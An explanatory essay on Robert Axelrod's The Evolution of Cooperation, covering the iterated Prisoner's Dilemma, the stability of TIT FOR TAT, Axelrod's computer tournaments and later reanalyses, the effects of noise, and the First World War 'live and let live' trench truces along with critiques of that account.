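# Robert Axelrod's The Evolution of Cooperation (1984): its claims and their reception

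## When egoists can cooperate without a central authority

In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the American political scientist Robert Axelrod examines how self-interested parties can come to cooperate when no one can force them to. He argues that they can if they are likely enough to meet again and each responds to the other in kind. He bases this argument on a simple game, a few mathematical propositions and the results of two computer tournaments. He also applies it to trench warfare in the First World War and, in a chapter written with the biologist William Hamilton, to animals and bacteria.

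Axelrod calls the parties "egoists", but the word is harsher than his assumption, which is only that concern for others does not settle every question of when to cooperate. An egoist pursues its own payoff, and that payoff may already include concern for others. A sister who cares about her brother counts his welfare as part of her own interest, yet the two can still quarrel.

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the famous answer to the book's question in 1651. He argued that cooperation needs a strong state, because selfish people without a government would compete so ruthlessly that life would be "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". Axelrod sets out to show that people can sometimes cooperate without a state, which matters most where none is available, as between nations. Another running example is the US Senate, whose members help one another and expect help in return. Early observers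 thought Washington's politicians treacherous, and Axelrod sees no need to assume that senators have since become better people. He perhaps overstates his contrast with Hobbes. In *Why do people cooperate?*, the game theorist Ken Binmore credits Hobbes with the view that rational cooperation does not require people to be nice. Axelrod agrees with that view but differs from Hobbes over whether cooperation requires an enforcer.

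### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Take two industrial countries that each keep up barriers against the other's exports. Both would gain if both dropped them. Yet whatever one country does, the other is better off keeping its own barriers, so the barriers stay. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher turned this kind of situation into a game in about 1950, and A. W. Tucker formalised it soon afterwards as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. With the numbers that Axelrod uses throughout, a player's payoffs are these:

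| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | R = 3 (reward for mutual cooperation) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **You defect** | T = 5 (temptation to defect) | P = 1 (punishment for mutual defection) |

The game must meet two conditions. The payoffs must be ordered T > R > P > S, and R must be greater than (T + S)/2, so that the players cannot do as well by taking turns exploiting each other. With Axelrod's payoffs, taking turns would average 2.5 points a move, against 3 for steady cooperation. The two players' payoffs need not be equal, or even comparable. For example, a journalist may gain a story and an official a sympathetic hearing.

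If the other player cooperates, you get 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way. The other player can work this out too, so you both defect and get 1 point each, when you could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Playing more rounds does not give egoists a reason to cooperate if both know how many there will be. Suppose there are exactly a hundred. Both defect in the hundredth because nothing comes after it. Since nothing they do in the ninety-ninth can change that, they have no reason to cooperate there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The argument depends on the players knowing which round is the last, and Axelrod thinks that in life people usually do not know when they will stop meeting.

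Axelrod also rules out most of the usual ways to escape the dilemma. The players cannot make enforceable threats or promises, leave the game, eliminate the other player, or change the other's payoffs. They also cannot see how the other treats third parties, so they have no reputations to go by and know only how the two of them have played so far. Real people do all of what these rules forbid, and Axelrod brings some of it back in later chapters, but the basic model shows how much cooperation is possible under these restrictions.

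The model also assumes little about the players. They do not have to be rational or even aware that they are making a choice, since they can act out of habit or imitation. Their cooperation does not have to benefit anyone else either. For example, two firms that cooperate to keep prices high do so at their customers' expense.

### The shadow of the future

If two players may meet again, one player's move today can change what the other does tomorrow. Axelrod calls this influence the shadow of the future and measures it with the discount parameter w, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next move relative to the current one. It is below 1 because people value later payoffs less and because any relationship may end, as when somebody moves away, changes jobs, dies or goes bankrupt.

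With w = 0.9, one point on every move is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − w), or 10. Endless mutual defection is therefore worth 10 points and endless mutual cooperation 30. With w = 0.5, they are worth 2 and 6.

A strategy is a complete rule for what to do after any history of play. Axelrod's argument relies mainly on two strategies: ALL D, which always defects, and TIT FOR TAT, which cooperates on the first move and then repeats the other player's previous move. His first proposition is that, when w is high enough, no strategy is best against every opponent. This is because the best response to ALL D is always to defect, but the best response to "permanent retaliation", which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever, is never to defect. A player has to make the first move before knowing which of these opponents it faces, so no strategy can be best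 against both.

Axelrod instead takes a method from the biologist John Maynard Smith and imagines a large population in which everyone uses the same strategy. The strategy is *collectively stable* if no single newcomer with a different strategy could score more against the natives than the natives score against each other. In game theory terms, the strategy is in Nash equilibrium with itself, meaning that nobody can do better by switching while everyone else stays put.

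In a population playing TIT FOR TAT, the natives always cooperate with one another, and each scores R/(1 − w). A newcomer can score more only by defecting at some point. Because TIT FOR TAT responds only to the other player's last move, the newcomer can do no better than repeat a short pattern, and Axelrod shows that only two patterns need checking.

One is ALL D. It earns T once and P ever after, which comes to T + wP/(1 − w). This is no more than the natives get when

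w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The other pattern alternates defection and cooperation. Each defection catches a native cooperating and each cooperative move runs into the retaliation, so the newcomer earns T, S, T, S and so on, or (T + wS)/(1 − w²) in all. This is no more than the natives get when

w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

TIT FOR TAT is collectively stable if and only if both conditions hold. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two fractions are 1/2 and 2/3, so the next move must matter at least two-thirds as much as the present one. At w = 0.9, well above that threshold, TIT FOR TAT players score 30 with each other, while a lone alternator scores about 26.3 against them and a lone ALL D player scores 14.

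The alternator sets the tougher condition because TIT FOR TAT forgives a defector after one cooperative move, and the defector can then defect again. Permanent retaliation does not have this problem and is stable when w is at least 1/2. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, accepts that no conditional strategy can sustain cooperation in less favourable conditions, but thinks permanent retaliation is dangerous to use. The other player cannot know about the threat until it is too late, and a single trial defection or misreading ruins the relationship for good.

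Most of Axelrod's everyday illustrations show relationships that are visibly ending. Customers of a failing manufacturer begin to find defects in the goods and refuse to pay. Caesar reported that Pompey's allies dropped him once they thought his prospects hopeless. These cases fit the theory but hardly test it, since an ally may also desert a loser who has nothing left to offer.

Any strategy that is ever the first to cooperate, not just TIT FOR TAT, needs a long enough future to be collectively stable. Its first cooperation gives ALL D a gain on that move, and only later losses can cancel it. Axelrod also proves that a *nice* strategy, one that is never the first to defect, can be collectively stable only if the other player's very first defection provokes it. Otherwise a newcomer could make that one defection without being punished. Axelrod calls such a strategy "provocable", which is slightly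 weaker than "retaliatory" because a provocable player may respond late and need not be certain to respond.

### How cooperation gets started

ALL D is collectively stable for any w and any payoffs that make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a lone cooperator among players who always defect gets only the sucker's payoff for cooperating. This is close to Hobbes's picture, and cooperation could never take hold if newcomers always arrived one at a time.

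Axelrod's solution is for reciprocators to arrive in small clusters. With w = 0.9 again, defectors score 10 with each other. A TIT FOR TAT player who meets a defector gets 0 on the first move and 1 on each move after it, for a total of 9, while two TIT FOR TAT players get 30 each. If a share p of a newcomer's meetings are with fellow reciprocators, its average score is 30p + 9(1 − p), which exceeds 10 when p is greater than 1/21, or about 5 percent. The threshold is this low because, compared with the 10 points defectors get from each other, a newcomer scores only one point less against a defector but twenty points more with another reciprocator.

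In Axelrod's set-up, the newcomers are so few that the natives hardly ever meet them, yet one in twenty of the newcomers' own encounters is with another newcomer. Random mixing would not produce that share, so the newcomers must live near each other, belong to the same circle, or have some other reason to meet. Axelrod tentatively suggests that in the early Congress, the boarding houses where small groups of representatives lodged together provided such a reason. Once the newcomers make up more than 1/17 of the population, they do better than the defectors even when everybody meets at random.

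The required share falls as the expected length of the game increases. At w = 0.99654, which corresponds to a median game of two hundred moves, the same formula gives about 1 in 580. Axelrod's figure of one in a thousand is slightly too low. At w = 0.5 the required share is one in five. Axelrod takes this case to show that cooperation can emerge even when games are very short, but 0.5 is below the 2/3 that TIT FOR TAT needs to be stable. The cluster could invade, but a player who alternated defection and cooperation could then do better than its members, with about 6.7 points to their 6.

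Clusters are less useful for invading a population that uses a nice strategy. Everyone in that population already gets R on every move, which is the most any strategy can average against itself, so a cluster of newcomers cannot do better among themselves. A nice strategy that keeps out a lone newcomer therefore also keeps out a cluster of any size.

Axelrod combines these results into a three-stage history. Cooperation starts when a cluster of reciprocators establishes itself among defectors. It spreads because reciprocity does well among many different strategies. Once established, reciprocity can protect itself against less cooperative strategies. Because clusters of reciprocators can invade a population of defectors but not the reverse, Axelrod concludes that "the gear wheels of social evolution have a ratchet". The propositions support the first and third stages. Axelrod bases the second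 on the computer tournaments, which TIT FOR TAT won.

### Does the ratchet hold?

Collective stability is weaker than the word "ratchet" suggests, because it permits ties. At w = 0.9, a player who always cooperates in a TIT FOR TAT population scores 30, the same as everyone else. Selection therefore does not remove such players, and their numbers can grow by chance without any visible change, since everyone is still cooperating. But a player who always defects scores 50 against each of them, compared with only 14 against a TIT FOR TAT player. With the book's payoffs, defection scores higher than cooperation once unconditional cooperators exceed four-ninths of the population.

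García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this an indirect invasion. They show that every equilibrium of the repeated game can be invaded indirectly when the future is long enough and the set of strategies is unrestricted. No strategy can be *evolutionarily stable* in the strict sense, which requires it to outperform any small group of mutants, not just tie with them. Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum had reached much the same conclusion in a 1987 *Nature* article, *No Pure Strategy Is Evolutionarily Stable in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*. Axelrod had said in a note that collective and evolutionary stability are equivalent for nice strategies, but the tie between TIT FOR TAT and unconditional cooperation shows that this is false in the strict sense.

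The proof about clusters has a similar gap, because it covers only newcomers who all use the same strategy. Suppose some newcomers use a suspicious version of TIT FOR TAT that defects on the first move, and others use TIT FOR TWO TATS, which defects only after two defections in a row. When TIT FOR TAT meets the suspicious player, the two fall into alternating retaliation and TIT FOR TAT scores about 23.7 at w = 0.9. TIT FOR TWO TATS does not retaliate against the opening defection and scores 27. As long as a few suspicious players keep arriving, TIT FOR TWO TATS does better than TIT FOR TAT.

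García and van Veelen also simulated the process. They started with populations of 512 and 1,024 players who always defected, matched the players at random, let them reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, and gave each a 1 in 10,000 chance of mutating into a new strategy of any complexity. They lowered T to 4 and set w at 0.75, well above the 1/3 that Axelrod's formula requires for TIT FOR TAT to be stable in his sense. The populations still cycled between cooperation and defection.

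These cycles count against the ratchet, but they don't support Hobbes either, because defection breaks down in the same way. Suspicious TIT FOR TAT players can drift into a population of defectors because they act just like defectors until someone cooperates with them. A newcomer who cooperates on the first two moves and then copies the other player can get them to cooperate. With Axelrod's payoffs and w = 0.9, this newcomer does better than the defectors once suspicious players make up about a tenth of the population. That takes much less drift than the four-ninths in the example above, although other mutants may reduce the drift needed in either direction. How much cooperation there is over time then depends heavily on which new strategies appear and how often. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) reports that mutation can increase cooperation because the variety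 it creates makes defectors less stable.

A different complaint is that Axelrod proved something game theorists already knew. According to the *folk theorem*, so called because it circulated in the 1950s without a clear author, if the future matters enough, almost any pattern of play in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least the payoff of mutual defection. Bendor and Swistak (2001) write in *The Evolution of Norms* that the amount of cooperation in equilibrium can be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. For example, two players could cooperate on odd moves and defect on even ones, and neither would gain by departing from the pattern if the other would then defect for ever. Bad equilibria can also rest on a mistake. Two suspicious TIT FOR TAT players who each take the other for an unconditional defector will defect for ever, and neither will see anything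 to correct the error.

TIT FOR TAT's stability therefore means that cooperation can last, but it does not explain why players would end up at that equilibrium instead of one of the countless others. In a 1998 review of Axelrod's sequel, *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Binmore is scathing about the attention paid to TIT FOR TAT, but he credits Axelrod with getting game theorists to treat evolution as the process that selects among equilibria, which has become their standard approach.

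Binmore, however, does not accept that evolution selects nice strategies. His review cites long simulations by the economist Daniel Probst in which reciprocators like TIT FOR TAT did well at first but "mean machines" eventually took over. The simplest of these, TAT FOR TIT, opens by defecting and begins to cooperate only after the other player has defected too. Two such players both defect on the first move and then cooperate for good. If the simulations are right, they damage Axelrod's case for niceness much more than his case for cooperation, since at w = 0.9 the pair still score 28 points each, compared with 30 for cooperating from the start.

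The political scientists Bendor and Swistak offer the best defence of Axelrod's intuition, although they think part of his original story is false. In *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation* (1997), they grant that many strategies can be stable and ask how common each must be to resist invasion. They prove that, under a standard model of evolution, retaliatory strategies of conditional cooperation need the smallest share of the population. Less efficient strategies need larger shares, and pure defection needs the largest. By Axelrod's figures, when only TIT FOR TAT and ALL D compete, with random meetings at w = 0.9, TIT FOR TAT needs 1/17 of the population to match ALL D, while ALL D needs 16/17 to match TIT FOR TAT. Bendor and Swistak's thresholds differ because their theorem allows for every possible invader, but their ranking is the one Axelrod needed. It makes cooperation the easiest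 equilibrium to reach and to keep, which is a much weaker result than a ratchet but a stronger one than the folk theorem offers.

In their later article, Bendor and Swistak point out that ties are unavoidable in repeated games, so the most any strategy can do is stop newcomers from spreading. They then ask which strategies can do this regardless of whether people change their behaviour by following payoffs, by conforming to the group or by some mixture of the two. Strategies under which players respond only to what the other player did to them, such as TIT FOR TAT, fail this test. Under the strategies that pass, players also punish people for what they did to somebody else. Players in Axelrod's basic model cannot do this because they never see how others are treated.

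## The advice to be nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear

Axelrod wanted to know how TIT FOR TAT would do among a mixture of strategies written by people trying to win, which the propositions about stability do not show. He borrowed a format from computer chess, asking people to send in programs and having the programs play each other.

### The two tournaments

For the first tournament, Axelrod invited game theorists from five disciplines and received fourteen entries. He added a program called RANDOM, which cooperates or defects with equal probability. Every program played 200 moves against each of the others and against a copy of itself. Under the usual payoffs, two players who cooperated throughout would get 600 points each, and two who always defected would get 200 each.

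TIT FOR TAT won with an average of 504 points a game. Anatol Rapoport, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, had entered it, and it was the shortest program in the field. It had already come second in a preliminary tournament and first in a variant of that tournament. Most of the entrants knew this, and many submitted programs meant to improve on TIT FOR TAT, but all of those scored lower.

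Axelrod then circulated a detailed analysis of the results and called for entries to a second tournament, partly through magazines for users of small computers. Sixty-two programs arrived from six countries, written by people ranging from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors of physics and evolutionary biology. Players in the first tournament had known which move was the last, but the rules of the second gave each move a 0.00346 chance of ending the game. In practice, Axelrod drew five game lengths in advance, averaging 151 moves, and used them for every pair. Anyone could enter TIT FOR TAT, but only Rapoport did, and it narrowly won again. It averaged 434.7 points a game to the runner-up's 433.9, while steady cooperation would have earned 453. Entrants as a group had learned something from the first tournament, and the average score rose from 2.10 points a move to 2.60.

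A strategy's score depends on which others it meets, so Axelrod checked whether TIT FOR TAT would have won against a different set of entries. He found that a strategy's results against five of the entries predicted its overall score almost perfectly. He then recalculated the tournament six times, five times giving one of those entries much greater weight and once giving more weight to the part of the scores that the five did not predict. TIT FOR TAT won five of the six recalculations and came second in the other.

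He also simulated later rounds, in which each strategy's share of the population grew or shrank in proportion to its score. By the fiftieth generation, the bottom third of the entries had almost disappeared. HARRINGTON, the only program in the top fifteen that could defect first, did well for about two hundred generations by exploiting weak strategies. As those died out, its score fell, and by the thousandth generation it was extinct. TIT FOR TAT led throughout. However, no new strategies could enter this simulation, so it could not have produced the cycles of cooperation and defection that García and van Veelen later found.

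### Four properties and four suggestions

Axelrod attributes TIT FOR TAT's success to four properties: it is nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear. In a chapter of advice, he makes four suggestions for players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They should not envy the other player's score, should never defect first, should answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, and should avoid being too clever. The warning about envy is new, while the other three suggestions restate the properties, with reciprocity covering both retaliation and forgiveness.

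The evidence for niceness is the strongest. In the first tournament, the eight nice entries took the top eight places, averaging 472 to 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Axelrod stretched the definition a little to include programs that defected first only in the last few moves. In the second tournament, the correlation between niceness and score was 0.58, and fourteen of the top fifteen programs were nice, compared with one of the bottom fifteen. However, niceness would have earned much less in a field with few other nice programs. Two nice programs each get about 600 points when they play each other, and in the first tournament a nice entry played eight of its fifteen games against a nice program, counting its own copy.

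The case for retaliation comes mainly from the second tournament, where some entrants wrote programs to exploit forgiving opponents. One program, TESTER, defects on the first move. If the other player ever retaliates, TESTER cooperates once as an apology and plays TIT FOR TAT from then on. If not, it soon begins defecting on every other move. TIT FOR TAT retaliated at once and scored 452 points, one fewer than steady cooperation would have earned. TIT FOR TWO TATS never retaliated, because TESTER never defected twice in a row, and scored about half as much. TESTER finished only forty-sixth. Axelrod writes that he began the project believing one should be slow to anger, and that the value of a quick response was one of his biggest surprises.

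The argument for forgiveness starts with JOSS, which plays TIT FOR TAT except that it defects one time in ten when it would otherwise cooperate. In one game against TIT FOR TAT, JOSS defected unprovoked on the sixth move. TIT FOR TAT retaliated on the seventh, JOSS retaliated for that on the eighth, and the two continued to take turns defecting. On the twenty-fifth move JOSS made another unprovoked defection, which started a second series of retaliations on the moves where each had still been cooperating. Both players then defected on every remaining move. JOSS won the game by 241 to 236, but each could have had 600. Axelrod concludes that a player has to think three steps ahead, because a defection gains points at once but may provoke retaliation, and the player's response to that retaliation may prolong the conflict.

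Axelrod also writes that FRIEDMAN, a nice program that uses permanent retaliation, scored lowest of the nice entries. His own table puts it seventh of the eight, with 473.4 points to the 471.8 of an entry by Morton Davis. FRIEDMAN's low score came largely from its games against a few opponents. One was DOWNING, which estimates how likely the other player is to cooperate after each of its own moves and then chooses whatever pays best. DOWNING initially assumes that its moves make no difference, so it starts by defecting twice. FRIEDMAN responded by defecting for the rest of the game and got 207 points, while TIT FOR TAT got 597. This difference accounts for 26 of the 31 points between their averages. Against RANDOM, which no strategy can make more cooperative, FRIEDMAN beat TIT FOR TAT's score by 157 points.

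DOWNING also provides the best evidence for clarity. Only TIT FOR TAT and the second-placed entry, by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, responded in ways that led DOWNING to calculate that cooperation was beneficial. The other six nice entries scored between 158 and 309 against it. Brevity is a separate matter, and Axelrod found that short programs did no better on average than long ones in either tournament. He acknowledges that TIT FOR TAT may also have benefited from its fame, because other entrants expected to meet it and designed their programs to cooperate with it.

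The advice not to be too clever covers several mistakes. One is forgetting that the other player responds to what you do, unlike the weather when you decide whether to carry an umbrella. Another is using a strategy so complicated that it may look random to the other player, who then has no reason to cooperate with it. Axelrod also counts FRIEDMAN's permanent retaliation as too clever, even though no strategy gives the other player a stronger incentive not to defect.

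Axelrod also advises players not to be envious. TIT FOR TAT cannot outscore its opponent in any game, because it never defects more often than the opponent has. It won both tournaments by doing fairly well with almost everybody. Axelrod had found that students playing the game in class compared their scores with their partner's even when he told them not to, and that sooner or later one of them would defect to get ahead. He recommends that players instead ask whether somebody else in their position could have done better against the same player. For example, a buyer gains nothing by paying a supplier late out of resentment at its profit. The advice assumes that players want points for their own sake. If they only want to finish ahead of the other player, always defecting is best, however long the game is likely to last. Critics of the book doubted that states could safely ignore relative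 gains.

### How forgiving to be

Axelrod does not present TIT FOR TAT as the ideal strategy, since no strategy is best against all others. He names three that would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered them. One was a version of DOWNING that initially assumed its opponents were responsive. Another was LOOK AHEAD, which used techniques from chess programs and had won the preliminary tournament. The third was TIT FOR TWO TATS, which would have averaged 532 points. Axelrod had mailed it to every contestant as a sample entry.

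The biologist John Maynard Smith entered TIT FOR TWO TATS in the second tournament, where it came twenty-fourth. Some contestants had concluded from the first tournament that they should be more forgiving, and others that forgiving players would be easy to exploit. Programs like TESTER hurt the forgiving entries without doing well themselves. So the right amount of forgiveness depends on whether endless retaliation or exploitation is the greater danger. Axelrod recommends something close to one defection for each one received, but concedes that he had no entries with slightly different ratios to compare.

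### Mistakes and misunderstandings

Neither tournament included errors in carrying out a program's move or in reporting it to the other program. People often make both kinds of error, known as noise, and TIT FOR TAT performs badly with them.

If two TIT FOR TAT players are cooperating and one defects by mistake, this sets off the same echo as a stray defection by JOSS. The echo lasts until another error, which is as likely to leave both players defecting as to restore cooperation. Once both are defecting, only a further error can change that. Over a long enough game, they both cooperate a quarter of the time, take turns defecting half the time and both defect a quarter of the time. Each player averages 3, 2.5 and 1 points a move in these respective states, or 2.25 overall, the same as if both had chosen their moves by tossing coins.

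Rarer errors slow the decline in TIT FOR TAT's performance, but it still falls to the same level. In *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, Molander (1985) found that performance deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

Axelrod knew about the problem and reran the first tournament with a 1 percent chance that a player would misread each move. To his surprise, TIT FOR TAT still won, but it did so because many of the other entries were even less forgiving and recovered from mutual retaliation less often. Two hundred moves is too short for the full decline, but two TIT FOR TAT players would still average only about 2.46 points a move at that error rate. By the last chapter, Axelrod suggests that cooperation would often be more stable if players departed from TIT FOR TAT and made their response "slightly less than the provocation."

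One repair is generosity, which means forgiving some defections at random. The two exploiters from the stability proof show how generous a player can safely be. Suppose the game is very long and the player forgives a share g of defections. ALL D then earns 5g + (1 − g) a move, which is no more than the 3 points for mutual cooperation if g is at most 1/2. A player who alternates earns 5 by defecting and an average of 3g on the following cooperative move. This total is no more than the 6 points for two moves of mutual cooperation if g is at most 1/3. So with these payoffs a player can forgive one defection in three without making exploitation more profitable than cooperation. A single mistake then leads to two retaliations on average before one player forgives. Molander likewise concludes that some unconditional generosity solves the problem without inviting exploitation. In 1992 the mathematical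 biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated a population subject to random errors, and generous TIT FOR TAT finally prevailed, as the philosopher Patrick Grim recounts.

The other repair is contrition. A contrite player who has defected by mistake accepts the other's retaliation without answering it, so the quarrel ends after one exchange. Wu and Axelrod (1995) tested both repairs in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Generosity worked very well against players who had not adapted to noise. Contrition did even better against players who had, because it restored cooperation quickly with no risk of exploitation. A third approach, Pavlov, which switches moves whenever the last one brought a low payoff, proved unreliable. Contrition requires players to know they were at fault. If you cooperate but the other player thinks you defected, the retaliation looks unprovoked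 to you, and you have no reason to be contrite. In a 2012 retrospective, Axelrod again accepted that simple reciprocity is vulnerable to misunderstandings and needs some generosity or contrition.

### Would TIT FOR TAT win again?

Even without noise, TIT FOR TAT's first place may have owed something to Axelrod's scoring method. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalysed the first tournament in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (This is Amnon Rapoport, who had co-written the sixth-placed entry, not Anatol.) They point out that chess and football tournaments rank players by games won, and that TIT FOR TAT comes last on this measure because it won none. They also tried a format in which three groups of five programs play and the group winners meet in a final. TIT FOR TAT won in 11 percent of the 756,756 possible group draws, compared with 30 percent for Tideman and Chieruzzi's program and 25 percent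 for the one Rapoport had co-written.

Counting wins rewards players for beating their partners by any margin, which contradicts Axelrod's advice about envy. The two-stage result is more interesting but rests on very small differences. In one of the finals that Rapoport and colleagues describe, a single point separated the winner from TIT FOR TAT. Both programs that overtook TIT FOR TAT gained about five points on it by defecting at the very end of a game whose length everyone knew, an advantage that an uncertain ending would have removed. The eight nice entries won 99.7 percent of the two-stage tournaments. The reanalysis therefore weakens the case for TIT FOR TAT in particular but barely affects the case for niceness.

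The programs from the first tournament are lost, but those from the second survive. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the old code working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times, since some of the programs make random choices and Axelrod had run it only once. TIT FOR TAT won 63 percent of the reruns, so its original victory was likely but not certain. Otto Borufsen's entry, originally third, won 31 percent. It plays much like TIT FOR TAT but can break out of alternating or mutual defection, and it checks every 25 moves whether the other player is worth cooperating with. The original runner-up fell to twelfth place, possibly because of a programming bug.

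Knight and colleagues then made 1 percent of moves go wrong. The average rate of cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent, and TIT FOR TAT dropped out of the top ten, below Borufsen's entry, which came tenth. This seems to contradict Axelrod's own test with noise, but he had used the first tournament's programs, which were fewer and less forgiving. Adding errors is also a little unfair to the entrants, who might have written different programs if they had known to expect them.

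They also ran the old entries in a noise-free tournament of 272 strategies. Borufsen's ranked highest of these, at sixteenth. Programs that researchers had trained by computer, rather than designed by hand, took eleven of the first thirteen places. An earlier paper, *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), describes a tournament of 176 strategies, repeated 50,000 times, in which TIT FOR TAT never came first.

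In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 45,600 tournaments with random selections from 195 strategies, varying the length of the games and the amount of noise. They found no strategy that did well in all conditions, and they conclude that the winners in this larger field fit a different set of rules from Axelrod's. The first is to "be a little envious". The others are to be nice when there is no noise or the games are long, to retaliate readily in short games and be generous in noisy ones, to adapt to how cooperative everyone else is, and not to be afraid of being clever.

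The new rules keep much of what Axelrod said about niceness and reciprocity but rightly reject his warning against cleverness. The strategy with the best median rank in Glynatsi and colleagues' moderately noisy tournaments was DBS, which builds a model of the other player and uses it to judge whether an unexpected defection was a mistake. Au and Nau introduced DBS in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (2006), having developed it for a noisy competition with 165 entries. Programs in Axelrod's tournaments that tried to work out the most profitable response to an opponent, such as DOWNING, often drew the wrong conclusions, but the fault was in those programs rather than in the idea of modelling an opponent.

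The disagreement about envy is narrower than the slogans suggest. Extortionate strategies, which try to secure a larger share of the points than their opponents, are extremely envious. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *An open framework for the reproducible study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, found that such strategies win many individual games but rank poorly overall, much as Axelrod would have predicted. The strategies that now come first cooperate with one another and exploit weak opponents. This works in a single tournament with many weak opponents. HARRINGTON also did well by exploiting weak opponents, until the simulated later rounds eliminated them. The new winners might last longer because they also do well against each other.

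## The First World War trenches and how to promote cooperation

Axelrod turns from tournaments between computer programs to a case with lives at stake, the trench warfare of the Western Front. He takes his history from *Trench Warfare, 1914–1918* (1980) by the British sociologist Tony Ashworth, who used diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions, along with some French and German material. Between the big battles, units on both sides often avoided hurting the enemy as long as the enemy did the same, a policy the soldiers called "live and let live".

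### How the truces began, held and ended

The first months of the war were mobile and very bloody. Once the lines settled, the fighting began to pause around meals, because both sides fetched their rations at about the same time. In November 1914, one British unit's ration parties had grown careless enough to laugh and talk on the way back. By Christmas, soldiers were fraternising widely, and over the next few months some arranged truces by shouting or signalling. Headquarters easily stopped these truces by court-martialling soldiers and punishing whole battalions.

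Unspoken arrangements lasted longer than explicit ones. Heavy rain made attacks almost impossible, and sometimes the two sides continued to hold back after the weather improved. In the summer of 1915, a British soldier explained that nobody shelled the crowded supply road behind the German trenches because the Germans would then cut off British rations too. Units also copied successful arrangements from neighbouring sectors.

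Each side deliberately showed that it could do harm if it wanted to. German snipers, for example, fired at a spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it. If one side went too far, the other often retaliated two or three times over, which is harsher than TIT FOR TAT. If both sides had always answered three for one, a single grenade would have led to three, then nine, then twenty-seven. Axelrod suggests that the side that started it usually accepted the heavier reply and stopped there, much as a contrite player does in the game with noise. Once, a German salvo landed while British and Saxon soldiers were standing in the open, and a Saxon climbed back onto his parapet to apologise and blamed "that damned Prussian artillery".

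The truces also had to survive changes of personnel. A battalion of about a thousand men swapped places with the one behind it roughly every eight days, and the departing soldiers explained the local understandings to the new ones. The artillery also threatened the truces, because it was harder for the enemy to hit and so had less reason to hold back. The infantry gave the artillery's forward observers treats and asked them not to start trouble. Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, cite Ashworth's finding that when enemy guns shelled the infantry, they got their own gunners to shell the enemy's infantry, who would then press their gunners to stop.

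Senior commanders wanted constant aggression, but they could not easily tell who was shooting to miss. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent a piece to headquarters whenever it had to prove it had been on patrol. A British gun fired at the same target at seven every evening, and some Germans crawled out beforehand to watch the shell burst. Headquarters saw such rituals as aggression, while the enemy recognized them as peaceful. Axelrod admits that his theory had not anticipated these rituals or the moral feeling behind the Saxon's apology. His model keeps the payoffs fixed, but in the trenches cooperation changed them by making the two sides care more about each other.

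The system ended when headquarters began sending raiding parties of ten to two hundred men to kill or capture enemy soldiers in their own trenches. A battalion could not fake a raid, because headquarters expected prisoners if it succeeded and casualties if it failed. Northcott and Alexandrova mention a short story by a soldier in which the Germans give the British a fresh corpse to show headquarters, on condition that they call off the raid and bury the man decently. Real raids left both sides unsure when the next would come, and men who had lost comrades wanted revenge. The British command had introduced raiding mainly to show the French that it was doing its share, and did not realise that it was destroying the truces.

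### Was it a Prisoner's Dilemma?

Ashworth did not describe the truces as a game. Axelrod treats the opposing battalions as the players, with shooting to miss as cooperation and shooting to kill as defection. He argues for each part of the Prisoner's Dilemma as follows:

| Condition | Axelrod's reason |
|---|---|
| T > R | Harming an enemy who is holding back weakens him for any later battle |
| P > S | Harming an enemy who is shooting to kill weakens him too |
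| R > P | If both shoot to kill, both suffer for little or no relative gain |
| R > (T + S)/2 | Both prefer steady restraint to alternating serious attacks |

The generals' payoffs differed from those of the soldiers in the trenches. The Allies expected to win a war of attrition, so their generals counted equal losses on both sides as progress.

Few people would dispute that soldiers preferred a truce to mutual killing. The first two conditions are harder to establish, and both assume that harming the enemy now improves a unit's chance of surviving a major battle later. Axelrod gives this assumption one sentence and quotes no soldier in support of it, although he quotes many soldiers elsewhere in the chapter.

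The political scientist Joanne Gowa challenged Axelrod's account in her 1986 review, *Anarchy, egoism, and third images*, quoting Ashworth's statement that "to restrict aggression was to increase chances of survival". The statistician Andrew Gelman made the same objection independently and later credited Gowa with making it first. In *Methodology as ideology* (2008), he argues that soldiers on the Western Front were not generally in a Prisoner's Dilemma, repeated or otherwise, because holding fire immediately reduced their own risk. A soldier who shoots gives away his position and may draw fire. If he gains nothing by shooting, his restraint needs no special explanation. *No Prisoner's Dilemma on the Western Front* (2005), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that the question is why the soldiers fought. Gelman's answer is that their commanders had to manipulate the situation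 to make them shoot.

One reader of Gelman's blog objected that he had ignored repetition, the key to Axelrod's argument. The reply, in the comments on *Joanne Gowa scooped me by 22 years*, was that soldiers would have had no reason to risk their lives by shooting even if they met only once. This is a good answer, because repetition explains cooperation only when players would otherwise be tempted to defect. If soldiers would have held their fire in a single meeting, the shadow of the future is not needed to explain why they held it in many.

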